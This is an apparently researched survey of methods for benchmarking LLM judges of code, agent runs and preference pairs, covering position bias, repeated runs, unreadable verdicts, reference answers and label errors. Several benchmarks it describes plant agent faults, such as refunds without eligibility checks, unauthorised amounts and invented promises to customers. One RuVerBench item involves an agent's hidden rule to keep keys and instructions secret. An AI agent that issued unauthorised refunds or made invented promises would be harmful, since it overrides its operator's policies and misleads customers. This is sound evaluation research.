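| A summary of what the code should do and what it does, then a comparison | 85.4% | 73.8% | 78.0% |

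Jin and Chen think asking for an explanation and a fix leads judges to assume something is wrong. The order of the output may matter too. In the second and third prompts, the verdict comes before the explanation, so the judge can't use its written analysis to reach the verdict. In the last two prompts, the analysis comes first.

The new prompts sometimes made results worse. On MBPP, another set of short Python problems, listing the requirements lowered GPT-4o's acceptance rate from 63.7% to 48.3%, and comparing behaviour lowered Gemini's from 66.5% to 62.5%.

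A more serious limitation is that the score covers only correct programs, so a judge that accepted everything would get 100%. The prompts that raised acceptance may have made the judges more accurate or just more lenient. To find out, a researcher would have to run the same prompts on faulty programs and report both error rates.

### Choosing between two programs

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using pairwise choice. Its 5,352 pairs are based on competition problems published between May 2023 and April 2025. For code generation and repair, the better program passes every test and the worse one fails at least one. For test generation, the judge chooses between two test cases, only one of which gives the right output for its input.

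| Task | Pairs | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-8B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | 2,103 | 82.0% | 71.2% | 58.3% |
| Code repair | 2,409 | 84.9% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Test generation | 840 | 79.5% | 54.1% | 53.2% |

Guessing scores 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average of the 26 judges. Models that reason at length did much better than those that don't, and Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, beat a 70-billion-parameter model trained as a judge. Jiang and colleagues also report scores for easy, medium and hard pairs, but they define difficulty by how many leading judges get a pair right, so low scores on the hard pairs partly follow from that definition.

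These scores don't show whether a judge can classify a single program, because the judge can use the fact that exactly one program in each pair is right. When Jiang and colleagues had QwQ-32B score each program separately from 1 to 5, it scored the right program higher in 46% of pairs, scored the wrong one higher in 7%, and tied them in 47%. Breaking the ties at random would give about 69% accuracy, compared with 77% when the model judged both programs together.

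The same judge's score also depends on which model wrote the code. When shown only the code, QwQ-32B chose correctly in 88% of pairs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet but 61% of pairs by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Jiang and colleagues suggest that coding style may influence judges. Problem difficulty is another likely cause, because a model can supply pairs only for problems it sometimes solves and sometimes fails. For a stronger programmer, those problems are harder, so its pairs are probably harder to judge.

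Jiang, Chen and colleagues report in the 2026 conference version that variable names and misleading comments can also affect the verdict. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports that superficial features can still influence the judge when it writes test cases before scoring.

Developers sometimes choose a judge for a different task based on its CodeJudgeBench score. In *DevBench*, Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues (2026) chose Gemini 2.5 Flash partly because it scored 74.7% on CodeJudgeBench, then used it to rate code completions from 0 to 5 for relevance and helpfulness. Success at picking correct programs is weak evidence that a judge can rate helpfulness. The team also compared Gemini's ratings with human scores on 450 completions and found a Spearman correlation of 0.81.

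### Finding the faulty step in an agent's run

An agent's run can contain a serious mistake even if its final message looks fine. In Mohammadi's customer-service test, each of the 300 faulty runs is a correct run with one step changed. There are six kinds of fault, with 50 runs of each. The judge that caught 86% of them, a 14-billion-parameter model told to check every step, missed most of one kind:

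| Planted fault | Caught |
|---|---|
| Calls the wrong tool | 100% |
| Looks up the policy for an invented product | 100% |
| Issues a refund without checking eligibility | 100% |
| Refunds an unauthorised amount | 100% |
| Stops too early | 96% |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | 18% |

The average would be little comfort to a company whose main worry is invented promises.

The judge named the exact faulty step in 217 of the 300 runs, or 72%. Some of the misses may come from how Mohammadi labelled the runs that stop too early. In those runs the mistake is a missing step, but the label marks the last step the agent took, so a judge that names the missing step gets no credit.

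Each faulty run is paired with its correct original, which helps show whether a judge detects faults or flags runs regardless. An 8-billion-parameter judge caught 99% of the faults but also flagged all 100 correct runs. Another judge saw only the customer's request and the final reply. For the first four kinds of fault, the reply was the same in the faulty run and the original, so this judge had no way of detecting the fault. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, and it flagged the originals equally often.

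### Success and side effects in AgentRewardBench

For *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), experts reviewed 1,302 web agent runs in which four language models worked on tasks from five existing benchmarks. For each run, an expert answered questions about whether the agent succeeded, whether it caused side effects and whether it repeated itself. If an agent ordered the right book but also changed the customer's default address, a single label for success would not record the address change.

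Many web-agent benchmarks use fixed rules, such as checking for an expected result, to decide whether an agent succeeded. Lù and colleagues found that these rules tend to undercount successes because they miss some valid ways of completing the task. A judge tested against such rules could lose points for correctly marking a run as successful, which is a good reason to use expert labels.

For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 931 phone-agent runs across 59 apps and used them to test the judging method from AgentRewardBench. People labelled 53% of the runs as successes. The judge receives the last screenshot and a summary of the steps, then assesses success, side effects, efficiency and repetition. Its accuracy on success ranged from 82.8% to 89.3%, depending on the model used.

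A simpler judge that saw up to 48 screenshots from the whole run scored 84.9% to 90.9%. With only the last screenshot, it scored 2.4 to 7.0 points lower for the four models tested both ways, probably because the last screen doesn't always show what the agent did earlier. The best scores are close to the limit of what the labels can measure, since pairs of human labellers agreed on 88.4% of runs before discussing their disagreements. But Wang and colleagues scored only the answer about success, so the results don't show how well judges notice side effects. They also warn that a judge that misclassifies 10–15% of runs can change how agents rank.

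### Tool calls with and without a reference answer

*AgentJudgeBench* (August 2026) tests judges on agents' plans for using software tools. It has 3,808 records from 15 business areas, each with 8 to 19 available tools and a request in easy, medium and hard wordings. Five models acted as agents, and six judges scored each plan twice, once with a reference plan and once without. The judges gave each plan 0, 0.5 or 1 for its choice of tools, the structure of their inputs, the order of the calls and how much of the request it covered.

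The reference labels come from a program that compares the agent's plan with the reference plan. If p is the program's score and s is the judge's, the judge's alignment is

alignment = 100 × average of (1 − |p − s|).

These are the results for plans by Llama-3.3-70B:

| Judge | Easy, with reference | Easy, without | Hard, with reference | Hard, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 96.6 | 95.6 | 87.5 | 84.4 |
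| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 95.2 | 83.0 | 84.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.5 | 95.7 | 82.2 | 84.6 |

The reference plan lowered GPT-5.4's alignment as a judge by 1.5 points and Gemini's by 3.9, averaged over all difficulties and the four agents other than GPT-5.4. The researchers attribute this to the judges following the reference too closely and penalising harmless differences in order. A follow-up test casts some doubt on this explanation. Gemini's alignment on medium and hard requests did not change when the researchers replaced the correct reference plan with one from an unrelated record. If Gemini had been comparing the plans closely, its alignment should have dropped a lot. Perhaps having any reference made it stricter.

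Without a reference, the judges scored almost the same on hard requests. The paper calls this a ceiling of 77% to 82% that a more capable judge can't overcome, but the ceiling depends on the agent. The six judges scored 69% to 73% on plans by the small model SmolLM3-3B, and 83% to 85% on plans by Llama-3.3-70B. One reason is that the prompt without a reference told judges to give full marks, a score of 1, by default. If a judge gives everything a 1, its alignment equals the agent's average score and so measures the agent rather than the judge. Changing the default to 0.5 raised average alignment by 5.6 points for SmolLM3-3B's plans but only 0.4 for Llama's.

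The program's labels also have flaws. It scores order by comparing the two plans position by position, so if the reference plan is A, B, C and the agent makes one extra call first (X, A, B, C), no position matches and the order score is 0. The program also marks down extra inputs that a tool would accept. In a check of 120 hard records, its labels matched a human annotator's 92.7% of the time overall but only 82.5% on inputs. The judge that ranks highest depends on which labels are used. With a reference plan, QwQ-32B agreed best with the program, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed best with the human.

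### Rubric checks in RuVerBench

For RuVerBench (June 2026), Peng and colleagues break quality into specific requirements. Each of its 2,458 items has an agent's output, one requirement and a human label for whether the output meets it. Of these, 1,615 cover research reports, which average 7,100 tokens, and 843 cover coding agents' runs, which average 49,400. The researchers removed requirements that were ambiguous or impossible to check, about 6% of the total, so judges may find real rubrics harder.

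In one simplified example, a hidden instruction tells a coding agent never to reveal secret keys and never to mention this rule. A user asks for a key, and the agent refuses, citing the rule. The run is judged on whether the agent avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. A judge passed the run because the agent had kept the key secret, but the correct label is a fail.

Peng and colleagues report balanced accuracy for each category of requirement. These are some of the results on coding:

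| Requirement about | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested outcome | 86.4% | 84.7% | 86.0% | 80.0% |
| Planning | 92.6% | 83.7% | 87.8% | 80.1% |
| Tool use | 89.7% | 90.3% | 72.1% | 59.2% |
| Rules | 88.9% | 87.3% | 86.0% | 69.8% |
| Average of the four | 89.4% | 86.5% | 83.0% | 72.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about the same as GPT-5.4 on the requested outcome but nearly 18 points lower on tool use. A judge may have to examine every tool call in a long run to check a requirement about tools. Planning and tool use are the smaller categories, so their scores are less certain, but a gap this large is unlikely to be noise.

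Gemini 3.1 Pro led on research reports with 94.7%. The human labellers averaged 94.5% against the final labels on research and 90.5% on coding, so the best judges were roughly as accurate as the individual labellers.

The judges mostly erred by accepting partial evidence for a whole requirement or by adding conditions that the requirement didn't contain, much as the judges in Jin and Chen's study rejected correct code. GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict on coding and too lenient on research reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 made largely different mistakes, with an average overlap between two judges' errors of 16% on research and 21% on coding.

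## Running the benchmark: answer order, repeated runs and prompt format

Llama 3.3 70B scores 66.4% on JudgeBench in *Reliability without Validity* and 48.6% in *J1*, although both papers used the same 350 pairs. Most of the gap probably comes from how the papers counted verdicts that change when the two answers swap places. To get a score that others can compare with their own, a researcher should:

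1. Fix the prompt, the model version, the temperature, the reasoning setting and the format of the verdict, and publish all of them.
2. For pairwise choice, show the judge every pair in both orders.
3. Run at least part of the benchmark several times with response caching off, since a cached run only returns the earlier answer.
4. Decide before the run how to count answers that contain no readable verdict.

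### Position bias and flip rate

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour the answer in a particular position. *Reliability without Validity* defines it as |P(A) − 0.5|, where P(A) is how often the answer shown first wins when the judge sees every pair in both orders. Each answer appears first once, so an unbiased judge has a P(A) of 0.5. The position flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the order is swapped.

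Suppose the judge must pick a winner. If it chooses the first slot both times on a share f₁ of pairs, and the second slot both times on a share f₂, then

flip rate = f₁ + f₂

position bias = |f₁ − f₂| / 2.

A judge that flips equally often in both directions has no position bias, however high its flip rate. These are some of the study's results, with repeat-run reliability measured by Krippendorff's alpha across three to five identical runs:

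| Judge | Repeat-run reliability, MT-Bench | Position bias, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 0.047 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |

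Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts across repeated runs, but it had the largest position bias of the 21 judges. Repeating a run with the answers in the same order can't reveal this bias, because the judge favours the same slot every time. *Reliability without Validity* therefore recommends checking that position bias is below 0.10 before trusting a judge with a reliability above 0.95.

The published bias figures are probably twice what the study's formula would give. By that formula, bias can't exceed half the flip rate, so Qwen's would be at most about 0.09. The published figures for Qwen and several other judges exceed this limit. The figures make sense if they are the difference between the two slots' shares of wins, |f₁ − f₂|. In that case, nearly all of Qwen's flips favoured the same slot. MiniMax M2.7 flipped almost as often but in both directions, and some of its flips were probably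 random, since it also had the lowest repeat-run reliability.

Flip rates also depend on how hard the pairs are. Across the 17 judges the study tested for consistency, the flip rate averaged 9.9% on MT-Bench and 17.3% on JudgeBench. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), the much older Llama 3 8B gave inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% of 1,120 pairs. Random choices would give 50%, so this judge must have strongly favoured one answer position.

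Researchers may reverse a judge's position bias without noticing if they move the source text within the prompt. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges choose between summaries of the same news article, each about a tenth of the article's length. The judges changed their choice on 24% to 53% of pairs when the summaries swapped places. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, they favoured the summary next to the article, which was the first when the article came before the summaries and the second when it came after them.

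Zarei and colleagues allowed the judge to answer "Equal" and had it reflect on each criterion before choosing, which reduced disagreement between the two answer orders by 44% to 65%. However, answering "Equal" in both orders counts as consistent, so a judge can look more consistent just by giving that verdict more often. Reports of the flip rate should therefore include the share of pairs for which the judge picked the same winner in both orders.

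Showing only one order is especially risky if the right answer is always in the same place. RewardBench's standard loading code puts it first in every pair, so a judge that always chose the first answer would score 100%. Cohen's kappa would be zero for every judge, even a good one, because when every reference label is "A", the agreement expected by chance equals the observed agreement. Randomising the order fixes both problems, but it doesn't show how often the judge changes its choice when the order is swapped.

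### Position-consistent accuracy

Position-consistent accuracy is the share of pairs that the judge gets right in both orders. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) describes testing both orders as standard practice and gives the formula:

position-consistent accuracy = (1/n) Σ 1[right in the original order and right in the swapped order],

where n is the number of pairs and 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

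Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 pairs right in each order. If it misses the same 20 pairs both times, its position-consistent accuracy is also 80%. If it misses 20 pairs in one order and a different 20 in the other, it gets only 60 pairs right both times. The other 40 are flips. As *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) points out, exactly one of the two verdicts on a flipped pair is right. So if the judge always picks a winner,

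position-consistent accuracy = average accuracy − flip rate / 2.

In this case, that is 80% − 20% = 60%. The same 200 verdicts can produce quite different scores:

| How the researcher scores the 60 consistent pairs and 40 flips | Score |
|---|---|
| Average accuracy over the two orders | 80% |
| A pair counts only if both verdicts are right | 60% |
| Flips become ties, and ties are left out | 100% |
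| Average the judge's probabilities over both orders, then pick a winner | 60% to 100% |

The last score depends on whether the judge was more confident when it was right. Subramanian's JudgeBench results use this method, while the 2023 MT-Bench study counted a verdict as a tie if it changed when the answers were swapped.

*J1* reports accuracy in one random order for PPE, RewardBench and RM-Bench, but position-consistent accuracy for JudgeBench. The paper's judge model, J1-Llama-70B, has a position-consistent accuracy of 61.2% on PPE and 60.0% on JudgeBench. Its accuracy in one random order on PPE's correctness pairs is 72.9%, and comparing that figure with the JudgeBench score makes JudgeBench look much harder.

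The difference between the two measures also explains much of the gap for Llama 3.3 70B. *Reliability without Validity* reported a 25.3% flip rate for the model on JudgeBench. If the model was about as accurate with the answers in the other order, its position-consistent accuracy would have been roughly 54%, compared with 48.6% in *J1*. Different prompts may explain the rest of the gap.

Testing a judge with only one answer order can overstate or understate its accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B got 67.4% of JudgeBench pairs right in one order and 42.3% in the other. Scoring each answer separately prevents the verdict from changing with the order, but can produce ties. When the 8-billion-parameter version of J1 compared the answers directly, it got 42.0% of JudgeBench pairs right in both orders. A version trained to score them separately got 57.7% right and tied on 8.0%.

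### Repeated runs

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't guarantee that a hosted judge will repeat its verdicts. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each at temperature 0 on Google's cloud platform. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts, verdicts changed between runs at a rate of 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 5% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ayyagari suspects that rounding differences and the way servers group requests cause the changes, but did not test either explanation.

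Higher temperatures make verdicts less stable. For *The Coin Flip Judge?* (June 2026), Yagubyan had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on the same pair. The rate was above 20% for 28% of the questions. At temperature 0, the average rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

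These rates are probably higher than they would be on most benchmarks, because Yagubyan chose pairs of similarly good answers. The order of the answers also varied randomly between runs, so the 13.6% includes both changes caused by answer order and random changes. Keeping the order fixed in one set of repeats and swapping it in another would separate the two.

Taking the majority verdict over several runs reduces the noise. If a judge gives its usual verdict with probability p on each run, and there are only two possible verdicts, the majority of three runs will match it with probability

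p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

For p = 0.8, this is 0.90. For p = 0.55, it is 0.57, and 11 runs raise it to only 0.63. In Yagubyan's data, 11 runs were enough for the majority to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time on average, but 50 runs weren't enough for the least stable questions.

Random changes affect a judge's overall score less than its individual verdicts because they partly cancel out. Suppose a judge is certain about 315 of 350 pairs and picks at random on the other 35. Its score would vary by about 1.7 points either way between runs. The choice of pairs creates more uncertainty, 3 points at 90% accuracy, so one run may be enough for a rough score. Repeats are more useful when individual verdicts matter, or when two judges or prompts differ by only a point or two. *Reliability without Validity* recommends at least three runs, Ayyagari at least five and Yagubyan at least ten.

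Absolute scores vary between runs too. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three judges each scored 15 items from Thai bar exams three times at temperature 0. Krippendorff's alpha across the runs was 0.998 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro.

Averaging repeated scores won't correct a judge that is consistently too harsh or too generous. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, notes that "replication sharpens a biased estimate". Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 made scores less repeatable, but shifted each judge's average severity by no more than 9 points on a scale of 1,000.

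### Unreadable answers

A judge may give a good explanation but leave out the verdict, or write it in a form the scoring program can't read. In one of Ayyagari's early tests, the program couldn't extract about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts from its free text. Ayyagari then used the platform's structured-output setting, which restricts the verdict to "A", "B" or "tie".

The rule for counting unreadable answers can change the score a lot. Suppose a judge gives 20 unreadable answers on 100 pairs and gets 72 of the other 80 right. Its accuracy is 72% if unreadable answers count as wrong, 90% if the researcher drops them, and about 82% if the program picks a winner at random for each one.

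Dropping unreadable answers favours a judge that produces them mostly on hard items. Counting them as wrong is fairer if the judge will run unattended in the same format, since a missing verdict is then a real failure. If the aim is to measure judgment alone, the researcher can ask the judge again, as long as every judge gets the same number of attempts. The share of unreadable answers belongs in the results whichever rule is used.

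Subramanian counted invalid outputs and failed calls as wrong. These made up only 0.74% of responses from Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.14% from Claude Opus 5.5, so counting them as wrong hardly affected either model's scores. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) instead first tests whether judges can produce structured output, then runs the accuracy tests only on those that can. This is reasonable for choosing a judge, but the final results exclude the judges that failed the first test.

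Unreadable answers may also affect the *J1* results. Llama 3.1 8B's position-consistent accuracy on JudgeBench should be about 36%, given its accuracy in each order and its flip rate of 37.4%, but the published figure is 32.3%. Pairs with a right verdict in one order and an unreadable one in the other would explain the difference if *J1* didn't count them as flips. For J1-Llama-70B, which probably followed the format better, the calculated and published figures agree to within half a percentage point.

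### Reference answers and checklists

Small changes in wording can alter individual verdicts. Yagubyan wrote two prompts with the same meaning and ran both on ten questions with two judges. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 cases. This is a small sample of close pairs, so some of the changes may be noise. Changing the judge's task can have a much larger effect.

Subramanian asked decision models to judge in three ways. In the simplest, the model chose between two responses. In the second, it answered a checklist of yes-or-no questions about each response separately, such as whether every fact was correct. Six questions were the same for every prompt, and Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote three to six more for each prompt. In the third, GPT-5.6 first solved the problem, and the decision model then judged whether each response's final answer agreed with that reference solution.

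These are the results for the weakest and strongest of the 14 models on JudgeBench:

| Method | Kev-4B, JudgeBench | Kev-4B, RewardBench 2 | d1-ultra, JudgeBench | d1-ultra, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct choice | 66.6% | 57.3% | 84.6% | 86.7% |
| Checklist | 68.3% | 71.0% | 84.3% | 81.0% |
| Reference answer | 88.0% | 68.5% | 93.4% | 79.1% |

Checklists mainly helped the weaker models. They raised LLMBar scores by 8 to 17 points for four of these, including Kev-4B. Among the five strongest models, only one improved significantly, and only on RM-Bench.

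The reference answer raised Kev-4B's JudgeBench score by 21 points and cut its gap with d1-ultra from 18 points to about 5. But GPT-5.6 had done the harder work of producing that answer, and Kev-4B only had to compare final answers. The 88.0% is therefore a score for the two models together, and a paper that reports it should name both. The combination cost $4.47 per 1,000 judgments, nearly all of it for GPT-5.6, compared with $6.76 for having GPT-5.6 judge the pairs itself with reasoning.

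References help less when a question has no single right answer. On RewardBench 2 prompts that set precise rules, such as avoiding a certain letter, Kev-4B scored 28% with a reference and 50% with a checklist. A response can break the rule and still agree with the reference, or follow the rule and say something different.

### Who writes the reference answer

A reference answer is most useful when the judge can't solve the problem, which is also when the judge is least able to write a correct one. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested this on 160 business and finance questions and 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Experts marked 1,200 model answers as correct or incorrect. The researchers then had judges choose between a correct and an incorrect answer, with different references in the prompt. These are GPT-4o's kappas with the experts:

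| Reference in the prompt | Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | Questions GPT-4o had answered incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o's own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| A human-written answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

GPT-4o seems to have judged worse with its own reference than with none on the questions it couldn't answer. It judged almost as well on those questions with a human-written reference as it did on the questions it could answer.

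A model's answers are a reasonable alternative to human-written references if someone checks them. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' average kappa was 0.69 with human-written references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's verified answers. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references that people had deliberately made wrong.

The references supplied with a benchmark need checking too. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4-written references for MT-Bench's maths and reasoning questions had a wrong answer or faulty reasoning. Subramanian used GPT-5.6's references without checking them, which worked on JudgeBench because GPT-5.6 could solve most of the problems. Skipping the check would be riskier on questions that GPT-5.6 often gets wrong.

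### Turning reasoning on or off

The reasoning setting can matter as much as the choice of model. In Subramanian's tests, reasoning raised JudgeBench scores by about 9 points for GPT-5.6 and 18 for Qwen3.5-4B. It also made GPT-5.6 less sensitive to answer order, cutting its flip rate from 9.7% to at most 2.6%.

The improvement from reasoning can be slow to compute. On a laptop, Qwen3.5-4B took a median of 117 seconds per judgment with reasoning, while Kev-4B, a decision model of the same size, took 0.7 seconds to answer a request.

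Reasoning can also use up the output limit before the judge reaches a verdict. Subramanian let Qwen3.5-4B think for up to 4,000 tokens, then forced it to answer if it hadn't finished. This happened for 26% to 63% of verdicts, depending on the benchmark. *Reliability without Validity* limited reasoning partly to avoid cut-off verdicts. Its score of 81.2% for GPT-5.4 on JudgeBench is therefore not comparable with the 93.1% for GPT-5.6 with reasoning, and the difference is little evidence of progress between the two models.

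## Checking the reference labels

A carefully run benchmark still gives a misleading score if its reference labels are faulty. Some labels are wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) reports a RewardBench pair about business etiquette in Japan in which the answer labelled as better falsely states that custom expects women to lead meetings.

Other items have more than one defensible verdict. In one fact-checking item, the claim and the article use different names for a football team, "Red Devils" and "United". A judge could reasonably call the claim supported by using background knowledge that both names mean Manchester United, but not by relying strictly on the article. Researchers can't fix an ambiguous item like this by changing its label, because no single label is correct.

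Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) give that example in *Verifying the Verifiers*. In 1,749 items from 14 fact-checking benchmarks, most of them part of LLM-AggreFact, they found 117 wrong labels (6.7%) and 159 ambiguous items (9.1%). Faults were much more common in some datasets than in others. After corrections and removals, the number of "unsupported" claims in the ExpertQA sample fell from 50 to 29, so faulty labels probably help to explain the low scores on that dataset.

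### Where wrong labels come from

Land and Bikel searched for wrong labels in RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench, JudgeBench and three multiple-choice tests, using the answers of 114 models. On a sound item, stronger models match the label more often than weaker ones. On a mislabelled item, they match it less often. The probability that a model of ability θ matches the label is

P = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b)),

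where σ is the logistic function, b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and c and d are the match rates for very weak and very strong models. Land and Bikel fitted each item once with d = 1 and once with d = 0, and flagged it if d = 0 fitted better.

GPT-5.4 judged 81% of the 874 flagged items to be mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. It did so by combining the assessments of several strong models, so the 81% measures how often flagged labels conflict with those assessments. A correct label would also conflict with them if the models shared a misconception.

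Reading the flagged items by hand, Land and Bikel found three common causes:

- **The rule that produced the label.** RM-Bench pairs a short right answer with a detailed answer containing a planted flaw, and sometimes the detailed answer is still more useful.
- **Errors in the source.** JudgeBench and PPE both take questions from MMLU-Pro, whose answer key has mistakes.
- **No single best answer.** Some items have duplicate options or two nearly equivalent responses.

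Wrong labels can also raise a judge's score. On preference benchmarks, most reward models agreed with the wrong labels about 38% of the time, but Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-8B, which scores high on RewardBench 2, agreed with 78% of them. Its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it to do well on them.

### Human checks on HaluEval, JudgeBench and RewardBench

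In their study of the decision model Jev, Li and colleagues had people check the labels of 183 items from a set of 990. These were all 163 items on which Jev, GPT-6 or both contradicted the label, plus 20 on which both judges matched it.

A member of the research team reviewed all 183 items without seeing the labels or the judges' verdicts, and with the responses in shuffled order. For pairs, the reviewer could also answer "both acceptable", "neither acceptable" or "cannot determine". Claude Fable 5.1 then reviewed the same items, and one of the authors settled the 39 on which the two reviews differed.

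| | HaluEval | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 240 | 350 | 400 |
| Jev and GPT-6 disagreed | 10 | 69 | 29 |
| People sided with GPT-6 / Jev / neither | 8 / 2 / 0 | 57 / 1 / 11 | 17 / 5 / 7 |
| Both judges contradicted the label | 26 | 15 | 14 |
| People sided with the judges / the label / neither | 24 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 4 / 10 | 5 / 4 / 5 |

On HaluEval, 23 of the 24 wrong labels in the last row marked an answer as hallucinated even though the evidence supported it. This probably happened because ChatGPT, when told to write a false answer, sometimes wrote a true one. In a related test, Li and colleagues found a question whose correct answer was "1930s" and whose supposedly false answer was "the period of Great Depression".

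The reviewers changed 28 HaluEval labels in all, which reversed the order of the judges:

| Labels used | Jev | GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 87.5% | 86.7% |
| After changing 24 that both judges contradicted | 97.5% | 96.7% |
| After changing 4 more, on which the judges disagreed | 95.8% | 98.3% |

The 24 shared corrections raised both scores by ten points without changing the judges' order, and the other four reversed it. Li and colleagues put the 95% interval for GPT-6's corrected lead at 0.4 to 5.0 points, but the lead depends on ten disagreements between the judges, which split 8 to 2. If the judges were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time. A larger set of 3,000 HaluEval answers gives better support for the new order, since GPT-6 also led there by 1.1 points, even with the original labels.

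Correcting the labels also reduced expected calibration error, from 0.123 to 0.010 for GPT-6 and from 0.070 to 0.017 for Jev. GPT-6 had looked overconfident largely because its confident, correct judgments were scored as errors when the labels were wrong.

JudgeBench had few wrong labels but many pairs with no clear winner. Of the 15 pairs that both judges got wrong, the reviewers could not pick a winner in ten. They found both responses acceptable in six of these, found neither acceptable in two, and could not tell in the other two. GPT-6 made 24 apparent errors in total, including these 15. The reviewers confirmed five of the 24, sided with GPT-6 on two and could not decide the other 17. Small differences between the strongest judges on JudgeBench may therefore depend mostly on pairs without a clear answer. The large gap between Jev and GPT-6 is real, though, and grew from 14.6 to 16.0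 points after the review.

The weakest part of the study is that it had only one human reviewer. Li and colleagues had planned for two people to review every item, but they replaced the second with the language model. The model agreed well with the human reviewer on HaluEval (a kappa of 0.81) and JudgeBench (0.74) but poorly on RewardBench (0.29), so another reviewer might have made quite different decisions there.

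### Label errors near the ceiling

Suppose there are two possible labels, a share e of the labels is wrong, and the judge is right on a share a of the items. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the label errors,

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

The second term is there because a judge that makes a mistake on a mislabelled item matches the label. With 5% of the labels wrong:

| True accuracy | Measured accuracy | Share of apparent errors caused by wrong labels |
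|---|---|---|
| 70% | 68.0% | 11% |
| 90% | 86.0% | 32% |
| 98% | 93.2% | 72% |

Label errors hardly matter for a weak judge, but they account for most of the strongest judge's apparent mistakes, so studying those mistakes to improve the judge would mostly waste time. *DeepFact* (2026) reports this pattern in fact-checking. It examined 36 disagreements between a fact-checking model and the benchmark's labels and attributed 32 to problems such as ambiguous claims.

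If a fraction e of the labels is wrong at random, the gap between two judges is multiplied by 1 − 2e on average, so with 5% of labels wrong, a true gap of 2 points becomes 1.8. That shrinkage alone wouldn't reverse the judges' order, but when two judges are close, a few errors that happen to favour one of them can reverse it, as the four wrong HaluEval labels did.

Benchmarks that select for difficulty are especially likely to contain wrong labels, because a wrong label makes an item look hard. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined this problem in image benchmarks and estimated from human checks that 36% of the labels in ImageNet-Hard were wrong. LLMBar and CompliBench also select items that a model got wrong, although LLMBar's researchers then checked the pairs by hand.

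### Why disputed items can't give an error rate

The reviewers checked nearly all of their items because a judge had contradicted the label, so dividing the 28 wrong HaluEval labels by 240 (11.7%) doesn't give the benchmark's error rate. Across the three benchmarks, both judges matched the label on 827 items, and the reviewers checked only 20 of these. They found no wrong labels and two undecidable pairs. With a sample this small, as many as 14% of the 827 labels, or more than 100, could still be wrong.

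If any of those unchecked labels are wrong, both judges are wrong too, because they gave the same verdict as the label. GPT-6's corrected score of 98.3% is therefore probably a little too high. Judges that give the same verdict are either both right or both wrong, so checking only the disputed items is enough to measure the difference in accuracy between two judges, but not the accuracy of either one.

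Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare a new diagnostic test with an imperfect one and retest only the patients for whom the two disagree. The review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* advises against this because it gives biased estimates.

Selective checking can also favour some judges over others. In the study by Seo and colleagues, the specialised fact-checker MiniCheck-7B ranked second of nine models before the labels were cleaned and fifth afterwards. People reviewed only the items on which at least one of four general language models contradicted the label. If MiniCheck correctly contradicted a wrong label that all four models accepted, nobody reviewed the label and MiniCheck was still marked wrong. OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second, and two of the four models were also from OpenAI. The cleaned ranking may be more accurate, but some of the change could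 come from how the researchers chose which items to check.

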